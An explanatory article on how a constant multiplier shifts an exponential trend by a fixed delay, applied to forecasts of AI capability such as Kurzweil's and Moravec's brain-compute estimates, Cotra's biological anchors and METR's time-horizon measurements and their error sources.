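# Exponential growth and constant factors: why a fixed multiplier matters little on a long trend curve, and when it does

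## What does a fixed multiplier do to a quantity that grows exponentially?

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. Money at a steady rate of interest grows this way, and so do bacteria in a fresh culture while the food lasts. Because the increase is proportional to the current amount, a colony three times as big adds bacteria three times as fast. The usual measure of the pace is the doubling time, which stays the same however large the quantity becomes. Exponential growth can be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". An economy that grows 2% a year is growing exponentially, with a doubling time of 35 years.

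Forecasters who extend an exponential trend often have to account for a fixed multiplier, or constant factor, which multiplies the whole curve by the same number at every date. For example, their measurements may be ten times too high, or the task they have in mind may need a thousand times more computing power than they first assumed. A common argument is that such a factor hardly matters, because ten is only a little over three doublings, a thousand is about ten, and a quantity that keeps doubling soon completes that many doublings. This argument is familiar from forecasts of artificial intelligence, but it applies to exponential curves in general and can be proved with school algebra.

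### Level and growth rate

Write x(t) for the size of the quantity after a time t, x0 for its size today and D for its doubling time. Each stretch of length D contributes one factor of two, so

x(t) = x0 × 2^(t/D)

The starting size x0 and the doubling time D determine the whole exponential curve. The starting size sets its level, which is how high the curve stands at a given date. The doubling time sets its growth rate, which is the proportional increase per unit of time, and a shorter doubling time means a higher growth rate. A manufacturer whose huge sales rise 2% a year has a high level and a low growth rate. The reverse is true of a start-up whose tiny sales double every six months.

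On an ordinary graph the two are hard to tell apart. An exponential curve lies almost flat for a long time and then shoots upward, and a higher level and a higher growth rate both look like an earlier take-off. A logarithmic scale separates them. On such a scale equal steps up the axis multiply the quantity by equal factors, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 sit at even distances. Taking logarithms to base 2 on both sides of the formula gives

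log2 x(t) = log2 x0 + t/D

where the base-2 logarithm of a number counts the doublings that make it up (log2 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8). This is the equation of a straight line, with the level as its height and the growth rate as its slope. Dividing the quantity by k at every date lowers the line by log2 k everywhere and leaves the slope alone. The result is a second straight line, parallel to the original.

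### The delay

Suppose the quantity matters because of what happens when it reaches some value M, the milestone. The original curve gets there when x0 × 2^(t/D) equals M, and solving for t gives

t = D × log2(M/x0)

Now divide the whole curve by k. The starting size becomes x0/k, the doubling time is still D, and the curve reaches M at

t = D × log2(kM/x0) = D × log2(M/x0) + D × log2(k)

because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Subtract the earlier arrival time from the later one, and what remains is the delay:

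delay = D × log2(k)

Dividing an exponentially growing quantity by a fixed number delays every milestone by the same amount of time, whatever the starting value and whether the milestone is a year or a century away. A quantity that stands at 1 today and doubles every year reaches 1,024 in ten years and about a million in twenty. If it starts at one-eighth of that size, it reaches 1,024 in thirteen years and about a million in twenty-three. Both milestones slip by three years because eight is three doublings. Multiplying the quantity by eight would instead bring both dates forward by three years.

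When a quantity grows linearly from zero, dividing it by ten makes every target take ten times as long to reach, so the delay is longer for more distant targets. Someone who saves £100 a month without interest has £12,000 after ten years and £24,000 after twenty. At £10 a month, those sums take a hundred and two hundred years. Dividing a curve by a fixed number is the same as sliding it to the right only when the curve is exponential.

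*Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, a 1978 article by the physicist Al Bartlett, illustrates this arithmetic with a well-known parable about bacteria that divide once a minute. A single bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00, and by noon the bottle is full. At 11:59, when the bottle is half full, the bacteria discover three empty bottles, quadrupling their total space. All four bottles are full by 12:02. Multiplying the milestone by four delays it by log2 4 = 2 doublings, or two minutes, just as dividing the curve by four would. Bartlett meant the parable as a warning to people who hoped that new oil fields would meet a growing demand for energy. An AI forecaster who says that a factor of four hardly matters is applying the same calculation more optimistically.

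Similarly, if the time needed to solve a problem doubles with each added unit of size, a computer a thousand times faster can solve problems only about ten units larger in the same time. A program that solves a problem of size 50 in an hour could solve one of about size 60 in an hour on the faster computer.

### What the delay comes to on the calendar

The delay is measured in doublings, so its length in months or years depends on how long a doubling takes. The table below covers four cases. Seven months is the doubling time that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports for the length of software task that AI systems could complete. The 3.6-month row is close to the faster pace since 2024, which *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip's explainer for policymakers, puts at around 3.5 months. Two years is the figure people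 usually quote for Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Thirty-five years is the doubling time of an economy growing at 2% a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Delay for k = 2 | Delay for k = 10 | Delay for k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months | 3.0 years |
| 7 months | about 3.3-fold | 7 months | 23 months | 5.8 years |
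| 2 years | 41% | 2 years | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| 35 years | 2% | 35 years | 116 years | 349 years |

A factor of ten equals one year of growth in the top row and more than a century in the bottom row. Even a factor of two takes more than ten times as long in the bottom row as a factor of a thousand takes in the top row. Whether a factor of ten matters therefore depends on the growth rate, and dismissing it for an economy growing at 2% means an error of several generations.

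The delay is proportional to the doubling time D, so if D is twice as long, the delay is too. But the delay grows only with the logarithm of the multiplier k. Raising k from ten to a thousand makes the error a hundred times larger but the delay only three times as long. People can therefore be very unsure of k and still be fairly sure of the date, provided they know D.

### When a curve counts as long

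The usual claim is that a fixed multiplier matters little on a long curve, where length is measured in doublings rather than years. Reaching a milestone M from today's value x0 takes log2(M/x0) doublings, and a multiplier of k adds log2 k more. If the milestone is a million times today's value, it is about 20 doublings away, and a factor of ten adds 3.3, which lengthens the wait by about a sixth. If the milestone is only four times today's value, it is two doublings away, and the same 3.3 doublings make the wait more than two and a half times as long.

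If a quantity doubles every seven months, dividing it by ten delays every milestone by about 23 months. The million-fold milestone moves from 11.6 years away to 13.6, and the fourfold milestone moves from 14 months away to 37. The delay is a minor error in a forecast of about twelve years, but it makes a 14-month forecast wrong.

A fixed multiplier can add a small share to the total wait and still add many years. The share depends on the number of doublings, not on how fast they come. For the economy growing at 2%, a millionfold increase takes about 700 years, so a factor of ten again adds only a sixth to the wait, but that sixth is 116 years. The claim that a fixed multiplier matters little is most convincing when the curve covers many doublings and doubles quickly.

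### The ratio stays and the gap grows

At any given date, the lower curve is still 1/k of the upper one. Suppose two savers put £1,000 and £100 into accounts with the same interest rate. After ten doublings, they hold £1,024,000 and £102,400. The ratio is still ten to one, but the gap has grown from £900 to £921,600. In general, the gap is (1 − 1/k) × x(t), a fixed fraction of the upper curve, so it doubles whenever the upper curve does.

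The poorer saver reaches every sum that the richer one does, but 3.3 doubling times later. That delay is what matters if each of them wants to buy a house at a fixed price. If they are bidding against each other for the same house, being able to match today's winning bid later doesn't help the poorer saver. A fixed multiplier does only shift the date at which a sum is reached, but knowing this helps only with questions about timing.

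### The time horizon

The exponential trend that AI forecasters argue over most is in time horizons, as measured by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR's researchers time skilled professionals on a set of software tasks, then have an AI system attempt each task several times. They fit a smooth curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the general definition: if p(t) is the probability that a system completes a task that takes a human time t, its time horizon at reliability level q is the value of t at which p(t) equals q. The same paper puts GPT-4's 50% horizon at about four minutes. A time horizon measures how difficult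 a task the system can manage, not how long it can work on its own, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A 50% horizon of some number of hours also doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task, since some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more (METR, 2026).

Time horizons measured at two reliability levels are a real example of nearly parallel trend lines. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but doubled every 204 days, against 207 days for the 50% horizons. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the stricter standard looks like a fixed multiplier. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) converts this multiplier into a delay of 14 months, or two seven-month doublings, before AI systems can do 80% of the time what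 they now do half the time. Two doublings correspond to a factor of four, the bottom of the measured range. A factor of six would make the delay about 18 months.

Measurement errors can work in the same way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between one person and another shifted the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. By the formula, that is 1.2 doublings, or a little over eight months at the seven-month pace. A smaller uncertainty, which foxphilip tells policymakers not to worry about, is whether the best model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. The difference is less than half a doubling, or about three months at the slower pace and six weeks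 at the faster one.

Jumps by the same factor need not be equally difficult, though. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps, because AI systems find tasks between 2 and 30 minutes about equally hard. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but they note that the statistical model behind it does not use release dates. METR found the straight line in the data, and nothing in the method guarantees that it will continue.

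### Three conditions

The derivation of the delay took three things for granted.

This reasoning assumes that the factor stays fixed. Suppose instead that a test exaggerates what AI systems can do, and that the exaggeration doubles every 14 months while the test results double every seven. The real quantity then doubles every 14 months. On a logarithmic scale, the lines for the test results and the real quantity spread apart, and the delay in reaching a milestone grows with the milestone's distance. ErnestScribbler describes one way this could happen in METR's data. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, the error would differ between short and long tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong as well as the level.

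It also assumed that the growth rate holds from now until the milestone. An error in k affects the estimate once, but an error in D is repeated in every remaining doubling. A wrong growth rate therefore causes the largest error on long curves, where a fixed multiplier matters least.

The formula also assumes that the quantity meets no limit before the milestone. Real growth usually slows as it nears a limit, often along an S-shaped logistic curve that looks exponential only in its early part. If the limit lies just above the milestone, a factor of two can determine whether the quantity gets there at all, yet the formula always returns a date. Bartlett's bacteria kept growing until 12:02 because they found more bottles. Without them, the colony would have stopped growing at noon, when its one bottle was full.

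## How have forecasters used this argument about computers and brains?

Forecasters have most often used the argument to predict when a computer will match the human brain. They estimate how many calculations the brain performs per second, extend the curve for how much computing a dollar buys, and find when it reaches that level. The brain estimate is the least certain part, because nobody knows how much of what a neuron does should count as calculation. But any error in that estimate acts as a fixed multiplier, so it only shifts the date.

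### Kurzweil's nine years

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this argument in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), printed in the magazine *Partisan Review*. The critic Edward Rothstein had suggested that the brain might be "many orders of magnitude more intricate" than Kurzweil thought (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). Kurzweil replied that his estimate was already on the high side and that an error would hardly matter. He said that being off by a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen years, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six.

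Kurzweil gave no doubling time, but his figures imply one. A thousandfold increase is almost exactly ten doublings, so nine years means about 11 months per doubling. A doubling time of 10.4 months fits all three of his answers, because it gives 8.6, 17.3 and 25.9 years, which round to nine, seventeen and twenty-six. At that pace, computing per dollar grows about 2.2-fold a year, and his last answer depends on that growth continuing for a quarter of a century.

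In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach that speed around 2023. He wrote that much higher or lower estimates "only shift the prediction by a relatively small number of years".

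The essay goes further than the reply because it treats growth as faster than exponential. Kurzweil calculated that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, a fixed multiplier causes a shorter delay the later it applies. Kurzweil estimated that a factor of 100 was equivalent to about six years of growth in 2001, and less after that. His 2023 date already includes one such factor, because his curve assumes that from 2000 onwards neural network arithmetic is at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculation. Without that assumption, his own growth rate moves the date to the late 2020s.

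### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec arrived at the same decade with an estimate of the brain's computing power 200 times lower. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions a second.

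This method avoids part of Rothstein's objection. As the blog Abstract Factory (2003) pointed out, Moravec's method doesn't depend on how complicated a neuron is inside, because he compared the output of a piece of nervous tissue with that of a program that does the same job. The weak step is going from the retina to the rest of the brain, which Moravec himself called "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*.

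Like Kurzweil, he converted factors into years. He wrote that the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. But he doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, so he based his forecast on a $1,000 computer with the same power, which he expected in the 2020s.

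Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s, and he listed them in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In 1974 he put the brain at 10^12 operations a second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s his estimate was 10^13, and he predicted that a $10,000 computer would match it by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate to 10^14 and cut the price to $1,000. Those two changes meant the forecast required a hundred times more computing per dollar, but the date stayed at about 2030 because computing costs had begun to fall faster.

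Over the whole period, his estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain rose a hundredfold, which is fewer than seven doublings, while the budget he assumed shrank by a factor of a few million, which is more than twenty halvings. His predicted date slipped by over forty years mostly because he stopped expecting anyone to spend billions.

### Objections to the brain estimate and to the method

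In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power left out most of what a neuron does. Newer experiments had shown that dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, produce electrical spikes and process information before it reaches the cell body. On this view, a single neuron resembles a small image-recognition network, and the brain's computing power is several orders of magnitude higher than Kurzweil thought. Dettmers also expected hardware growth to slow, contrary to Kurzweil's forecast, and concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway rise in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

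Dettmers's higher brain estimate could not have pushed the date past 2100 on its own. Growth also had to slow a great deal. At 10.4 months per doubling, the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 contain 89 doublings, enough to offset an error of nearly 27 orders of magnitude in the estimate. Even at two years per doubling, growth over that period would offset an error of a factor of several hundred billion.

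Other critics thought that computing power was the wrong thing to measure. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were already sufficient for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If he was right, the date depended on those breakthroughs, and no multiplier on computing power could settle it. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, took the opposite view, that growth in computing power determines how fast intelligent machines develop. Kurzweil called sufficient hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected to get the software by scanning and copying the brain.

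### Cotra's biological anchors

The most elaborate version of the argument is by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world economy as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated the brain's computation at about 10^15 operations a second and the AI model's at ten times that, to allow for the model's cruder design. She called this adjustment "a relatively modest constant factor".

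Training adds a much larger multiplier. In Cotra's formula, training compute is the product of three numbers: the operations the model performs per second of experience, the seconds of experience in each training example, and the number of examples. Her biggest source of uncertainty was the second number, which she called the effective horizon length. It describes how long a model must act before it gets useful feedback, which is different from METR's time horizon. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and a year has about 32 million seconds, so her median estimates ran from 10^31 to 10^38 operations.

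Cotra also considered other anchors, such as the computation in a human childhood and in all of evolution. The combined estimate gave some weight to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 operations, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. In AXRP's 2021 interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she put the spread at about 22 orders of magnitude.

To turn this into dates, she forecast how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the computing needed, and how much more developers would spend. Together, these forecasts gave the year in which somebody could afford each level of compute. If prices halved every 2.5 years, as she assumed, cheaper hardware alone would take about 183 years to cover 22 orders of magnitude. The other two trends shortened that considerably. Her best guess was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, as Astral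 Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports, and a 50% chance by about 2052. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her figure for 2100 as 80%. So she put 70% of the probability in the roughly seventy years from 2031 to 2100, despite an enormous range of compute estimates.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* objected that all three growth forecasts were single numbers. The spread of dates therefore reflected her uncertainty about the compute needed but not about growth. She had also spent most of her time on the compute estimate and relatively little on the trends, though she warned readers that the trends were the less reliable part. Under the delay formula, dates are far more sensitive to the doubling time than to the factor, so the trends deserved more of her time than the compute estimate.

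The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky repeated McCarthy's complaint. He distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Holden Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report did not make.

### What a dollar of computing has bought since

Computing per dollar has grown for some eighty years, but at very uneven rates. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) collected the older measurements. In the 1980s and 1990s, computing per dollar grew tenfold about every four years, a doubling time of over 14 months. Kurzweil's doubling time of 10.4 months was therefore faster than the average even for those two decades. Between about 2011 and 2017, growth for the cheapest hardware slowed to a rate at which a tenfold gain would take 10 to 16 years.

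Later studies concentrated on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI models. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* examined 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that performance per dollar on 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, rose 40.8% a year. The most recent measurement, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, weights each AI chip by how much buyers spent on it and shows growth of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

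The table applies these rates to Kurzweil's three errors.

| Computing per dollar | Doubling time | Delay for a thousand | Delay for a million | Delay for a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's reply, 2000 | 10.4 months | 9 years | 17 years | 26 years |
| 1980s and 1990s | 14 months | 12 years | 24 years | 36 years |
| Cheapest hardware, about 2011–2017 | 3.0–4.8 years | 30–48 years | 60–96 years | 90–144 years |
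| GPUs, 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 25 years | 49 years | 74 years |
| NVIDIA datacenter GPUs to 2025, 16-bit | 2.03 years | 20 years | 40 years | 61 years |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 17 years | 34 years | 51 years |

At the latest rate, a thousandfold gain in performance per dollar would take 17 years instead of Kurzweil's nine, with a range of 14 to 23 years under Epoch's margin of error. Rates measured over short periods can be badly misleading. From early 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year, and at that pace a thousandfold gain would take well over a century. Then buyers moved to NVIDIA's next generation of chips, and performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year, close to the rate Kurzweil had assumed.

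### What failed in each forecast

Kurzweil's forecast failed because computing power per dollar grew more slowly than he expected, whether or not he was right about the brain. By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought an average of about 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations a second. That is roughly 230 times less than the 2 × 10^16 he had expected around 2023. If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, the gap will take another 13 years to close.

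The same $1,000 almost exactly meets Moravec's target of 10^14, in the decade he named. This comparison slightly overstates what the money buys, because it uses the chips' peak speed on one kind of arithmetic and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer. Even so, Moravec's later hardware forecast has held up well, while his 1970s forecasts failed because he misjudged what people would pay. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain is 200 times Moravec's. Hardware would close that gap in less than seven years at Kurzweil's pace, but it takes 13 years at the measured pace. As a result, $1,000 of hardware has already reached Moravec's estimate but is not due to reach Kurzweil's until the late 2030s.

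Cotra forecast hardware well. Her 2.5-year halving time for the cost of computation matched the GPU record up to 2021 and was slightly slow for the years since, although *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* had criticized it as too optimistic. Her error was in algorithmic progress, which she assumed would be 30% a year. Scott Alexander's review of the forecast, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten), gives a measured rate of 200%. The combined gain from chips, spending and algorithms was 10.7-fold a year, while her model predicted 3.6-fold. The anchors people had argued about mattered little, since Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's dates. Cotra was right that the forecast could tolerate a huge uncertainty in the constant factor, but Alexander estimates that her median was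 still about twenty years too late.

These figures are also relevant to McCarthy's objection. Better algorithms contributed a threefold gain each year, nearly as much as the 3.6-fold growth in computing, so ideas mattered about as much as hardware. But the algorithms improved steadily, and researchers could express the gains as a multiple of compute. Alexander sees no sign so far of the new approach that Yudkowsky thought would invalidate the calculation.

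When forecasters repeat Kurzweil's argument today, their choice of what to measure matters as much as the growth rate they find. Kurzweil and, in his later work, Moravec tracked how much computing $1,000 buys, but AI developers don't train their models on $1,000 computers. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, a sum closer to the Apollo programme than to the personal computer in Moravec's comparison. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and growth at that rate makes up a thousandfold error in only 4.3 years. That rate depends on budgets growing much faster than the economy. If budgets level off, hardware progress alone will take about seventeen years to make up the same error.

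## How much time is a tenfold measurement error worth on the AI time-horizon trend?

METR made a version of Kurzweil's argument when it published its time-horizon trend in March 2025. It wrote that if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, arrival dates would move by only about two years. Horizons have grown faster since then, and at the latest measured pace the same error would move the dates by about one year. Calculating this shift is easier than finding out how large the errors are and whether they affect old and new models equally, as a fixed multiplier would.

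### How METR measures a time horizon

METR described its method in a paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), and in a blog post with the same title (2025). The original test had 170 automatically scored tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The other 66 were single steps of 1 to 30 seconds, which METR wrote so it could also measure models from before 2023. The tasks range from picking out the shell script in a list of four files (three seconds) to achieving a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies (eight hours).

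METR times professionals who have about five years' experience and work as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. The original study used over 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Where METR had no usable human time, it used a value supplied by an expert. It did this for 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite, by Nguyen and Fithian's count.

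In the logistic curve that METR fits to each AI system's results, the chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits both numbers separately for each system. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best public model in the original study, the fitted h was around 50 minutes.

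### Two years in 2025, one year now

The seven-month doubling time came from 13 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. At that pace, a tenfold error equals 23 months of growth, which METR rounded to two years. But METR was confident only that the growth rate was between one and four doublings a year. A tenfold error equals 40 months of growth at one doubling a year and 10 months at four.

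Two years was also a large share of the forecast wait. METR forecast when AI systems would complete tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. That is 200 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, or 7.6 doublings. If the true horizon had been ten times shorter, the wait would have been over 40% longer.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the recent trend became steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the new figures, put the growth at tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of compute spending.

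That slowdown had not happened by 20 November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Their update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

| Trend | Doubling time | Delay for a twofold error | Delay for a tenfold error |
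|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 6.4 months | 21 months |
| Since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 5.4 months | 18 months |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 4.3 months | 14 months |
| Since 2024, original suite | 109 days | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 2.9 months | 10 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 12 months |

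The January revision also shows that measurement errors don't always act as a fixed multiplier. On the new tasks, the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. OpenAI released these models 21 months apart, so the implied doubling time fell from 5.2 months to 3.6. Neither horizon estimate changed by more than a factor of 2.4, but the doubling time changed this much because they moved in opposite directions. The doubling time in METR's own trend since 2023, which uses more models, fell less, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

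The revision raised the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in that data, by 11%. On its own, this increase brings every forecast date forward by less than a month. The shorter doubling time brings the forecast date for month-long tasks forward by more than five months.

### How large the known errors are

In March 2026, METR published a note on its modelling assumptions that gives a size for each source of error. The largest was the choice of tasks. METR has about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the result depends heavily on which kinds of task are common at a given length. METR measures this error by recalculating the horizon many times on random resamples of its tasks. The results often vary by a factor of two in either direction, which is 3.6 months of growth at the current pace.

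The measured horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and a steep logistic curve assigns such failures almost no probability. These failures therefore flatten the whole fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR demonstrated this by refitting the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

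The task lengths themselves also contain errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within about threefold of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within fourfold. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, so the errors inflate the horizons instead of simply canceling out. To estimate by how much, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to a data set with no noise. This suggested cutting the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no cut to 60%.

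Some corrections would raise the horizons. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but a task that some professionals fail is probably harder than it looks from the successful times alone. Counting the failures raises horizons by 28–47%, according to ErnestScribbler. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the human times by about 25%, as METR noted in a separate post on the limits of time horizons.

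| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Change in dates at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | often twofold either way | 3.6 months either way |
| Shape of the success curve | up to 35% lower | up to 2.2 months later |
| Leaving out public tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 2.7 months later |
| Noise in task lengths | about 30% lower (0–60%) | 1.9 months later (0–4.8) |
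| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1.3–2.0 months earlier |
| Ordinary average of human times | about 25% higher | 1.2 months earlier |

No single entry comes close to a factor of ten. METR also tried some of the downward corrections together, and the lowest result for Claude Opus 4.6 was just over five hours instead of twelve. That would delay every date by four and a half months.

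But the full statistical uncertainty for that model was about as large as METR's hypothetical tenfold error. Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a twelvefold range. That range equals 13 months of growth at the current pace, or just over two years at the old seven-month doubling time.

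An interval that wide hardly affects a forecast for the 2030s, but it makes a forecast for the end of the year very hard to check. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a best horizon of around 24 hours by December, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Only weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative, though she was careful not to take the number literally. The bottom of the interval is close to the previous record of roughly five hours, and the top is well above what she had thought likely for the whole year.

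### Errors that affect only the newest models

Several of the errors in the table are much larger for the newest models than for older ones, so they change the slope of the trend as well as its level. Noise in the task lengths made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. Leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, but generally changed other models' horizons by only 5–10%. If the newest horizons are too high and the older ones are about right, recent growth has been slower than it looks.

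METR economist Tom Cunningham raised a similar worry about the long tasks. Humans had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. If those estimates are systematically too long or too short, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

The trend since 2019 is less sensitive to measurement error because it covers such a wide range of horizons. METR argues that it doesn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, a sixfold difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released six years later, had a horizon 6,000 times longer in the first case and 1,000 times longer in the second. A line through just those two models gives a doubling time of 5.7 months or 7.2 months. That difference is noticeable, but this calculation puts the whole error on one end of the line, and including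 the models in between would reduce its effect. The same sixfold error on a trend with only five or six doublings would change the growth rate by almost half.

So the long-run doubling time of seven months is more certain than the recent one of three or four months. But the November update, which used much longer tasks, still gave 3.6 months, so the faster pace is less likely to be an artifact of the few long tasks in the old suite.

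### What higher reliability costs

A person who needs an AI system to succeed four times out of five must settle for shorter tasks. Setting p to 0.8 in the logistic formula and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore depends only on β, the steepness of the curve. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a 2025 post in *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio is 5.5, in line with the four- to sixfold gap in METR's original data. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they take about nine months to grow by that factor.

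In METR's standard fit, the gap looked much wider for Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours compared with just over one. A tenfold gap would be worth a year on the trend. Much of the gap seems to come from the fitting method, which flattens the curve when a model fails a few easy tasks. When METR tried using the same β for all AI systems, the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 shrank to about fivefold, close to GPT-5's.

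If β is the same for every system, so is 4^(1/β), and switching to the stricter standard multiplies every time horizon by the same factor. This version assumes that the gap is constant, so it can't prove that it is. But when METR hid a group of related tasks from each fit and tested how well the curves predicted the results on those tasks, the shared β did better than any alternative. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with METR's standard fit and found that the shared β did better on eleven of twelve measures.

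The near-identical growth of METR's published 50% and 80% horizons is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve and are not independent measurements. A model that improves on very hard tasks can have a lower 80% horizon as a result, because its curve becomes flatter.

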